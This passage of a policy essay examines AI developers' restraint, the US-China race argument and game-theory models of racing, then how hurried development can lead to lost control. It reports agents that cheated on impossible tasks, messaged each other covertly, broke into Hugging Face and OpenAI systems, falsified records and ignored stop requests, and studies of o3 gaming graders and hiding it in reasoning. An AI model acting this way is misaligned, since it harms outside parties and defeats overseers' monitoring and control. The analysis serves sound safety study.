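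On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company's own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR called this a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all.

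The decision is good evidence that a frontier developer can put a safety concern ahead of a launch. It is unclear how much OpenAI gave up, because it had already released GPT-6 Astra and followed it with a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models. OpenAI might well have held the model back both for safety and to protect its reputation, which is how a race to the top is supposed to work. Withholding the model from the public doesn't determine how OpenAI uses it internally, though Jain said the company was committed to safety there too.

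Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development and was probably a greater sacrifice. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the longest stage of training a new model, from November to January. Amodei said this would give the company at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to safety work. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary.

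If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead, which is why Amodei called the delay "very substantial". The company also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve later models. Many safety studies take much longer than that, but the waiting period is one of the few restrictions that apply at the point where recursive self-improvement would begin.

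These steps complicate the criticism of Anthropic's new policy, but they don't resolve Williams and Freund's concern that the company is no longer required to pause. Nine months after dropping that promise, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, as the policy allowed. The old promise would have required it to pause whenever safeguards were not ready, and to stay paused until they were. This time Anthropic chose the date and length itself, and it can end the delay without breaking any rule. The delay shows that the company is willing to give up some speed, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a safety problem took a year to solve and a rival was about to overtake it.

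A third kind of restraint limits a model's abilities without slowing it down. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but the previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Moonshot accepted a weaker result on a test where rivals compete, and it did so outside the US market for talent and reputation that Amodei describes. The measure targets misuse and does little about misalignment.

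The companies that held back in 2026 still intended to stay at the frontier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) saw a conflict of interest in Amodei's call that September for the whole industry to slow down. He agreed that a race to the bottom was a real danger, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. A leading company does benefit from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. Anthropic's own delay is harder to explain that way, because it gave its rivals time to catch up.

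Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't believe that. His other reason for continuing is that authoritarian states might otherwise build powerful AI first, a concern that no agreement among American companies could remove.

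## Fear of a hostile rival as a reason to hurry

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states brings a malicious actor back into the argument. But fear of such a state can lead to a loss of control even if the state never builds or misuses AI, because others may hurry to build it first. In that case, the system's builders meant well, and the state they feared took no part in the failure.

Fear of a hostile rival helped to produce the atomic bomb. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, begins with Edward Teller's realisation in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but physicists still worried about a catastrophe until the first test in July 1945. They went ahead partly because the United States had feared a German bomb. Germany had surrendered two months before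 the test, but the war with Japan continued.

The argument for hurrying AI rests on three premises:

1. The rival will not stop.
2. Coming second would be intolerable.
3. The leader will use its lead well.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for hurrying depends on these premises. Suppose hurrying raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 20 percent but cuts the chance of a hostile rival winning from 40 to 10 percent. If the rival's victory would be half as bad as losing control, hurrying is worthwhile, because cutting the rival's chance by 30 points does as much good as cutting the chance of losing control by 15, and hurrying raises that chance by only 10. But if the rival speeds up in response, so that its chance of winning falls only to 30 percent, hurrying does more harm than good. Both calculations rely on the third premise, that the leader's own victory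 is harmless.

### The argument in Washington

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the first two premises on 8 September 2026. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

President Trump reached the same conclusion for a different reason. On 26 September, just after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he said the United States would not slow AI down. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as preferring not to cooperate "because we're leading by a lot". Three days later, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better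 products than Chinese ones. The two governments had, however, just agreed to set up an AI safety channel. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that heavy regulation would "lose the race to China".

Bessent worries that China could overtake the United States, while Trump says China is far behind. A country with a large lead could give up some of it to make AI safer, so Trump's premise could equally support slowing down. He replies that cooperation would give the lead away. That is a good reason not to share methods for making AI more capable, but a weaker reason not to compare safety tests. Trump has called the fear that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", so he sees little danger to weigh against the benefits of speed. Bessent's argument for speed is harder to answer because it could persuade someone who takes the danger seriously.

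AI companies also cite the threat of a hostile rival as a reason to hurry. But Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that the strongest pressure on American companies since ChatGPT's release seems to have come from one another. If China stopped competing, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing for the same customers and researchers.

### Whether China would stop

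The Chinese government says it wants cooperation. At the 2026 World AI Forum, Xi called for a global framework based on consensus and for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements, including Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning about "reckless competition among countries". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, chose the statements to show that China is willing to coordinate. In June 2026 a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that AI should not become a domain of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*).

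Beijing was much cooler towards the pacing proposals of American AI executives. Two days after Amodei published his, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had combined his call for pacing with a call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes Guo's remarks as a reply to the call for curbs, so they were not quite a refusal to slow down. Amodei's essay also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Beijing is unlikely to welcome a slowdown proposed by someone who describes China's success as a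 danger.

None of these statements commits China to pausing, even if the United States does, and China gives up little by making them. A country that is behind gains if the leader slows down. China's calls for "open and inclusive" development also suit a country that wants better access to chips. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power.

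Each side can therefore see the other's safety proposals as an attempt to gain an advantage. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. Bessent may be right that China would not pause under present conditions. It is still unknown whether China would join a pause that both countries could verify, and Trump's refusal to work with Xi on governing AI leaves that untested.

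### How talk of a race can help to make one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the language of a race as a danger separate from those of an actual race. People who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners whether or not the belief is true. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company needed to be about 68 percent sure that its rival would be careful before caution became its own better choice. Officials who keep telling the public that the rival will never hold back make it harder for a company to be that sure.

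Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this and largely agree. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no obvious sign in China's public behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country in a desperate race.

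They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which knows more about AI than the public does and benefits from policies that favour speed. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that the language of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions.

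The evidence that Americans describe China as racing is stronger than the evidence that China is not racing. A secret programme would leave few public traces, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does in public. China also clearly competes in AI. The state invests heavily in chips, and Chinese companies try to match the best American models. But Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes that the government is aiming for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Even if he is right about where that story came from, Chinese leaders can hear it too, and Rendall and colleagues warn that those leaders may feel compelled to join a race they did not start.

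### How close the contest is

Judged by their released models, Chinese companies look close behind American ones. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, describes shock in Silicon Valley at how near Moonshot's Kimi K3 came to the best American models. But comparing released models leaves out computing power, and American export controls limit China's access to the most advanced chips.

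A shortage of chips would matter most if AI systems took over much of AI research, because a country with more computing power could run more of these systems. A company only months behind in released models could still be unable to keep up after that.

Chinese models may have come so close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. China's commerce ministry calls the accusation groundless and distillation a normal practice. To the extent that the Americans are right, their own progress also helps Chinese companies advance, so going faster would widen the lead less than Bessent's argument requires. Protecting models from copying would then do more to preserve the lead than going faster would.

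### Whether second place would be intolerable

An authoritarian government with a large lead in AI could be very dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this a reasonable fear, given how much such a system could do to coerce and manipulate people. Critics of racing therefore can't assume that a careful country will be safe if it falls behind.

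How bad it would be to come second depends on what the leader could do with its lead. If the first state to build superintelligence could destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons, it could dictate terms to them. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from carrying out such an attack. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, the United States has less to fear from a Chinese lead, but also less to gain from its own.

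The greatest danger may come from treating second place as the worst possible outcome. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials who think this way could accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treated defeat as worse than nuclear war. Bessent's "nothing else matters" comes close to that view. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the view corresponds to enmity near 1, the level at which teams take the greatest risks.

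### What rivalry between states adds

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. It could lose the race. It could provoke a war, for example if one state saw the other's AI systems rapidly improving themselves and attacked before the balance of power shifted. Or the winners could lose control of the AI they had built, a danger that older arms races did not pose.

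They give several reasons why rivalry between states would make losing control of AI more likely. States face the same pressure as companies to skimp on safety. States also keep secrets from each other and from the public, so outsiders have less chance to find mistakes. Governments may build AI specifically to increase their power, and a misaligned system built for that purpose would be harder to contain than one built to write advertisements. No regulator can impose safety rules on both the United States and China.

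Careful states could still disagree about whether a system is safe. If each decides alone, the most optimistic one acts first, even if most of the others have judged the risk correctly. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It grows with the number of states or companies that could act alone, so the high cost of frontier AI limits it for now. Better methods could later allow many more of them to build dangerous systems.

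These are mainly reasons to expect a danger, and they don't show how large it is. A state might even take more care than a company, because it would suffer more of the harm from a disaster in its own territory and can wait longer for revenue. But those advantages make little difference if its leaders believe that losing the race would be as bad as the disaster.

### When a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner gave a more hopeful reason to race. He argued that the United States could use part of a "healthy lead" to do extra alignment work just when AI began to improve itself, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

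Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires China to let the lead grow without attacking, and then to accept American terms. It also requires an American government that wants to use the lead for safety, but the Trump administration speaks of dominance and has shown little concern about alignment. An American monopoly could help someone seize power inside the United States. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that perfect security is impossible and that the safety buffer often used to justify fast development would be absent, because a rival could erase the lead by stealing the leader's model.

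*Safety Not Guaranteed* shows when a lead could work as Aschenbrenner hoped. In its model, two states want to be the first to use a technology that brings a decisive advantage. Their knowledge grows by chance through three levels, and the technology is completely safe only at the highest. Before reaching that level, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, while victory gives a state 0 and defeat gives it −*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, between 0 and 1.

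Suppose, with invented numbers, that both states are at the middle level and waiting. Each has an even chance of winning safely, so waiting has an expected value of −*e*/2. One attempt with the weaker version has an 18 percent chance of winning and a 2 percent chance of disaster, and otherwise changes nothing. The attempt is better than waiting if 0.2 × *e*/2 is greater than 0.02, which means *e* must be above 0.2.

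Suppose one state is a level behind and expects to lose if it waits. To get the same performance, it has to use technology it barely understands, so its attempt has a 10 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster. The gamble is worth taking if 0.2*e* is greater than 0.1, which means *e* is above 0.5.

| Enmity | A state that is behind | Two level states | Safer situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
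| Below 0.2 | Waits | Wait | Both are safe |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Waits | Use the weaker version | One state has a clear lead |
| Above 0.5 | Gambles, with a 10% risk per attempt | Use the weaker version, with a 2% risk per attempt | The two are level |

In the full model, the state that is behind can catch up. This changes the exact thresholds, but Stafford and colleagues prove that the same three-part pattern holds under certain conditions. A lead gives the leader time for safety if its rival can tolerate losing or is too far behind to win by gambling. If the chance of winning in the last example were 2 percent instead of 10, the gamble would be worthwhile only at enmity above 0.83. But a lead can make the race more dangerous if the rival is hostile and fairly capable. The leader may even act sooner, to finish before its rival causes a disaster.

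U.S. chip controls on China could therefore have opposite effects, leaving it either too weak to gamble or capable and much more hostile. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model as a general argument for widening or closing gaps between great powers. In the model, lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster, so they suggest that building trust may be a better policy than managing the gap. The model also has important limits for AI because it assumes that research advances at a fixed rate, so states choose when to use a technology but not how fast to develop it, and that a disaster is always worse than losing.

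The model also complicates an appealing proposal for reducing the danger, because making a technology safer also makes it more tempting to use. Rendall and colleagues want states to share solutions to the alignment problem even with rivals, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence. But in one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version when it has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither uses the technology while one is behind, and once they are level they use only the weaker version. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

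This effect is weaker between bitter rivals, because they would probably use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer helps. As the United States and China become more hostile, each can rely less on a lead for safety and gains more from making the other's systems safer.

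## How hurried development could end in lost control

Hurried development can end in lost control only if the AI system has a dangerous fault, its developers miss the fault or leave it alone, and the system can do harm before anyone stops it. All of this happened on a limited scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and they broke into another company's computers without being told to.

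### How training can reward the appearance of success

Modern models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. But a grader can score only what it can measure, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. If a model passes by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, it gets the same reward as for honest work, so training makes cheating more likely too.

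The problem is worst on tasks that have no honest solution. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task 1,000 times and fools the grader ten times. Only those ten attempts earn a reward, so cheating is all the model can learn from the task. A developer could remove such tasks, or reward the model for reporting that it is stuck, but would first have to find out which tasks are impossible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Before going ahead, it had asked in its written reasoning whether this was allowed.

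A model may also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who preferred finishing the task. Each copy then had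 to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version sided with the grader far more. The same tendency also rose during training on average across 14 coding evaluations, though more in some than in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the later versions responded much as the earlier ones had, so it is unlikely that they had simply become more impressionable.

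Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained further to cheat shifted by 86. Learning to cheat on particular tests may therefore make a model more likely to follow a grader's supposed preferences in general.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how a finished product behaves. The researchers suspect, so far based more on reasoning than on evidence, that safety training may not remove the habit. A model could learn what graders reward in the situations the training covers and still pursue only the reward.

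### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing AI agents with ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well they can break into software. Each agent had to attack a particular program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI risks, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. OpenAI intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to each other. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of what followed.

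Some tasks in ExploitGym were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on these found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal system. OpenAI later found that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. They also found a way onto the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

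Many of the agents had already worked out their flags by cheating, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the attack could not have improved their results. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, although it agrees that reasoning about the scorer kept agents going after they had their flags. If METR is right, then besides cheating on a task, the agents were studying the process that judged them, which is close to the reward-seeking in the o3 experiments.

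Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. It then treated another agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as permission and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

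Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and a security alert led staff to discover the activity the same day. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes the company calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

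OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot". It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

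California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state's case may depend partly on what OpenAI knew beforehand. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

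### Whether competition was to blame

No one told the agents to attack Hugging Face or wanted them to, so the incident is good evidence that AI systems can cause serious harm without a malicious actor. It is much weaker evidence that competition leads to such harm, because OpenAI blames its training, the impossible tasks, missing safeguards and a slow response to warnings, but not a rush to beat its rivals. METR's investigation covered how the agents behaved, but not OpenAI's earlier training incidents or planned remedies.

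Some of the risk would exist without rivals. Developers weaken a model's safeguards in such tests to find out what it can do, and a developer without competitors would need to know that too. The lack of monitoring is more likely to reflect competition. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Competition may explain the gap, because monitoring takes staff and computing power, but outsiders can't tell whether it was just an oversight.

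In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he believes that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August and was about to join METR, so he knows the pressure at one company well. His essay gives no evidence about why OpenAI left these tests unmonitored.

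OpenAI's loss of control was temporary, because staff could stop the runs and isolate the model once they noticed the agents. But by then the agents had been acting outside human direction for eleven days, and Hugging Face had no way to switch them off.

### Why faults take time to find

Such incidents can produce a huge amount of evidence. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and used roughly $400,000 in free credits for AI models. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation of this kind of incident could take weeks or months. It would have to establish whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

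A quick search for AI incidents can miss serious ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. The fourth case came to light in August, while staff were gathering material for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on sale for about six months by the time the case was discovered. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

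Finding an incident is also easier than explaining it. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. A model that attacks a real system while believing the system is simulated may be mistaken rather than misaligned. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration was the best explanation, but later walked the letter back.

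In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The misconfiguration can't explain this incident, because the institute gave the model access deliberately. Anthropic published the assessment on 23 October, more than eleven weeks after the institute reported the incident.

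More testing doesn't always help, because a model may recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models choosing the users' preference over the grader's because they suspected that the choice was being graded. Reading a model's reasoning helps but can also miss things. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 acted to please the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts but discussed it in only 30 to 32 percent, so they must sometimes have acted that way without writing about it.

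### When AI speeds up AI research

There is less time for such work if AI systems do more of the research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

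It is less clear how much of the acceleration comes from AI itself. Claude now "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to a critic whose list of complaints about the company Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. But leading a quarter of the tasks does not mean speeding up progress by a quarter, since the slowest remaining step may set the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential data, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help other developers advance, so competition limited what the public could learn about a danger.

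Faster progress makes delays in noticing a fault more dangerous. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board at OpenAI and the alert of 19 July. If AI research became four times as fast, models would improve as much in eight weeks as they previously did in 32. A fault that was minor when somebody first saw it could be dangerous by the time the right people heard about it.

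Warning systems can also fall behind. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, says that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. It adds that the models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

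Recursive self-improvement could also pass faults from one model to the next. If a reward-seeking model wrote the training tasks and graders for its successor, it might unintentionally build in the same weaknesses, and people would have less reason to look closely at work that scored well. No published incident is known to have happened this way, so the concern is theoretical for now.

AI can also speed up the search for faults, since no human team could have gone through 481 million transcripts. If oversight sped up as much as capabilities, faster research need not be more dangerous. But AI systems improve most easily at work that developers can score automatically, such as making code run faster. Cotra (2026), who was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine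 human control. She adds that uncertainty about recursive self-improvement makes it hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk, even over a few months.

### What kept the risk low at Anthropic

Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low as of July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous report. Writing on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the company's evidence far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

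Companies are working to make their models more capable, so it matters why the risk is low now. Good safeguards could keep it low as models improve, but if it is low because models are weak, it will rise with each more capable model unless alignment and safeguards improve as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The company considers it very unlikely that there is severe, widespread misalignment it has failed to notice. If it did exist, Anthropic thinks its measures would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

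METR's conclusion is a judgement based on limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### What extra time would buy

Amodei thinks that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when some researchers called for a pause, because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

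The opposing view is that developers learn how to make AI safe mainly by building and deploying systems, so slowing down also slows the learning. The July incident gives this view some support. OpenAI had developed instructions and controls for its public products that it did not use in the tests. It later found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym. Amodei's comparison with bacteria also supports this view, since it implies that researchers could not get useful evidence until models were stronger. A company that studied its current model for two years might also become expert in faults that the next model doesn't have.

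But deployment would not have revealed this problem, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. Building the model revealed the problem in May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Developers need both new models and time to learn from them. Pacing as Amodei describes it would still allow new models, so the practical disagreement is about how long to study each one before training the next. Developers can also learn from failures only if the failures are small enough to recover from.

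More time alone probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the round of tests that led to the attack, and nobody made full use of them. The decision to resume testing matters more. After agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage on 4 July, the security team closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service, and restarted the cybersecurity tests by 8 July. A rule against resuming until somebody understood what the agents had been doing would have slowed development somewhat and might well have prevented the attack. Using monitoring that OpenAI already had, or spending a few weeks removing impossible tasks, might also have prevented it.

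Reward-seeking is a harder problem, and nobody knows whether a year of research would solve it. As in Gan's model, the value of a delay depends on what safety researchers learn from it. OpenAI's mistakes suggest that developers could usefully spend the first months of a slowdown on problems they already know how to fix. The value of later months depends on research that hasn't happened yet. Cotra argues that companies and outside scientists would learn faster if evaluators published much more of the evidence behind their conclusions. Benton thinks that even holding progress at its present pace, instead of letting it accelerate, could be beneficial.

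### From cheating on a test to catastrophe

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that such faults would lead to a catastrophe. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score and showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to stop, and gained nothing, and the damage was small. More capable models might also make fewer such mistakes, and Højmark and colleagues themselves note that further training usually makes models better at judging what a grader rewards.

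That last point is less reassuring than it seems, because a model that never misjudges its grader could still ignore what its developers want whenever that conflicts with what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to be least reliable where oversight is absent or can no longer affect it, and think that in an extreme case it might try to seize control of the process that rewards it. This goes far beyond breaking promises in coding tests, and they present it as a possibility.

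A system can seek power even if power is not its goal. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. These help with almost any goal, including a trivial one.

Amodei replies to the sceptics that the July agents were harmless mainly because their capabilities were limited. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own forecast, and it assumes that defences would improve more slowly than the attackers. METR thinks limited capabilities explain the low risk at Anthropic, which supports his reasoning but not his timeline.

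People might be able to recover even from a disaster on that scale. They would lose control permanently only if the systems kept running after their developer noticed them and tried to shut them down, for example on computers the developer doesn't own. OpenAI describes no agent that copied its own weights to outside computers in July, so the company was able to stop the agents by ending the runs.

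## How control could be handed over step by step

OpenAI could end the July attack by stopping its agents, because nobody depended on them. AI systems that ran a bank's lending or a country's power grid would be much harder to switch off, even if they had never disobeyed anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition would lead people to lose control in this way, by handing over one decision after another. An organisation that insists on close human oversight is slower and more expensive than one that lets AI decide, so it either copies its rivals or loses business to them.

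### How a market could give up human review

Suppose several freight companies use AI to decide which jobs to take and what to charge, and at first a person reviews every decision. The numbers in this example are invented. Review takes a day and costs $10 per decision. Without review, mistakes cost the company an average of $2 per decision and cost outsiders $15. The company's other costs are $90 per decision. Competition keeps the market price $4 above a typical company's costs. Customers pay $4 less for each day they wait beyond the usual time and $4 more for each day they save.

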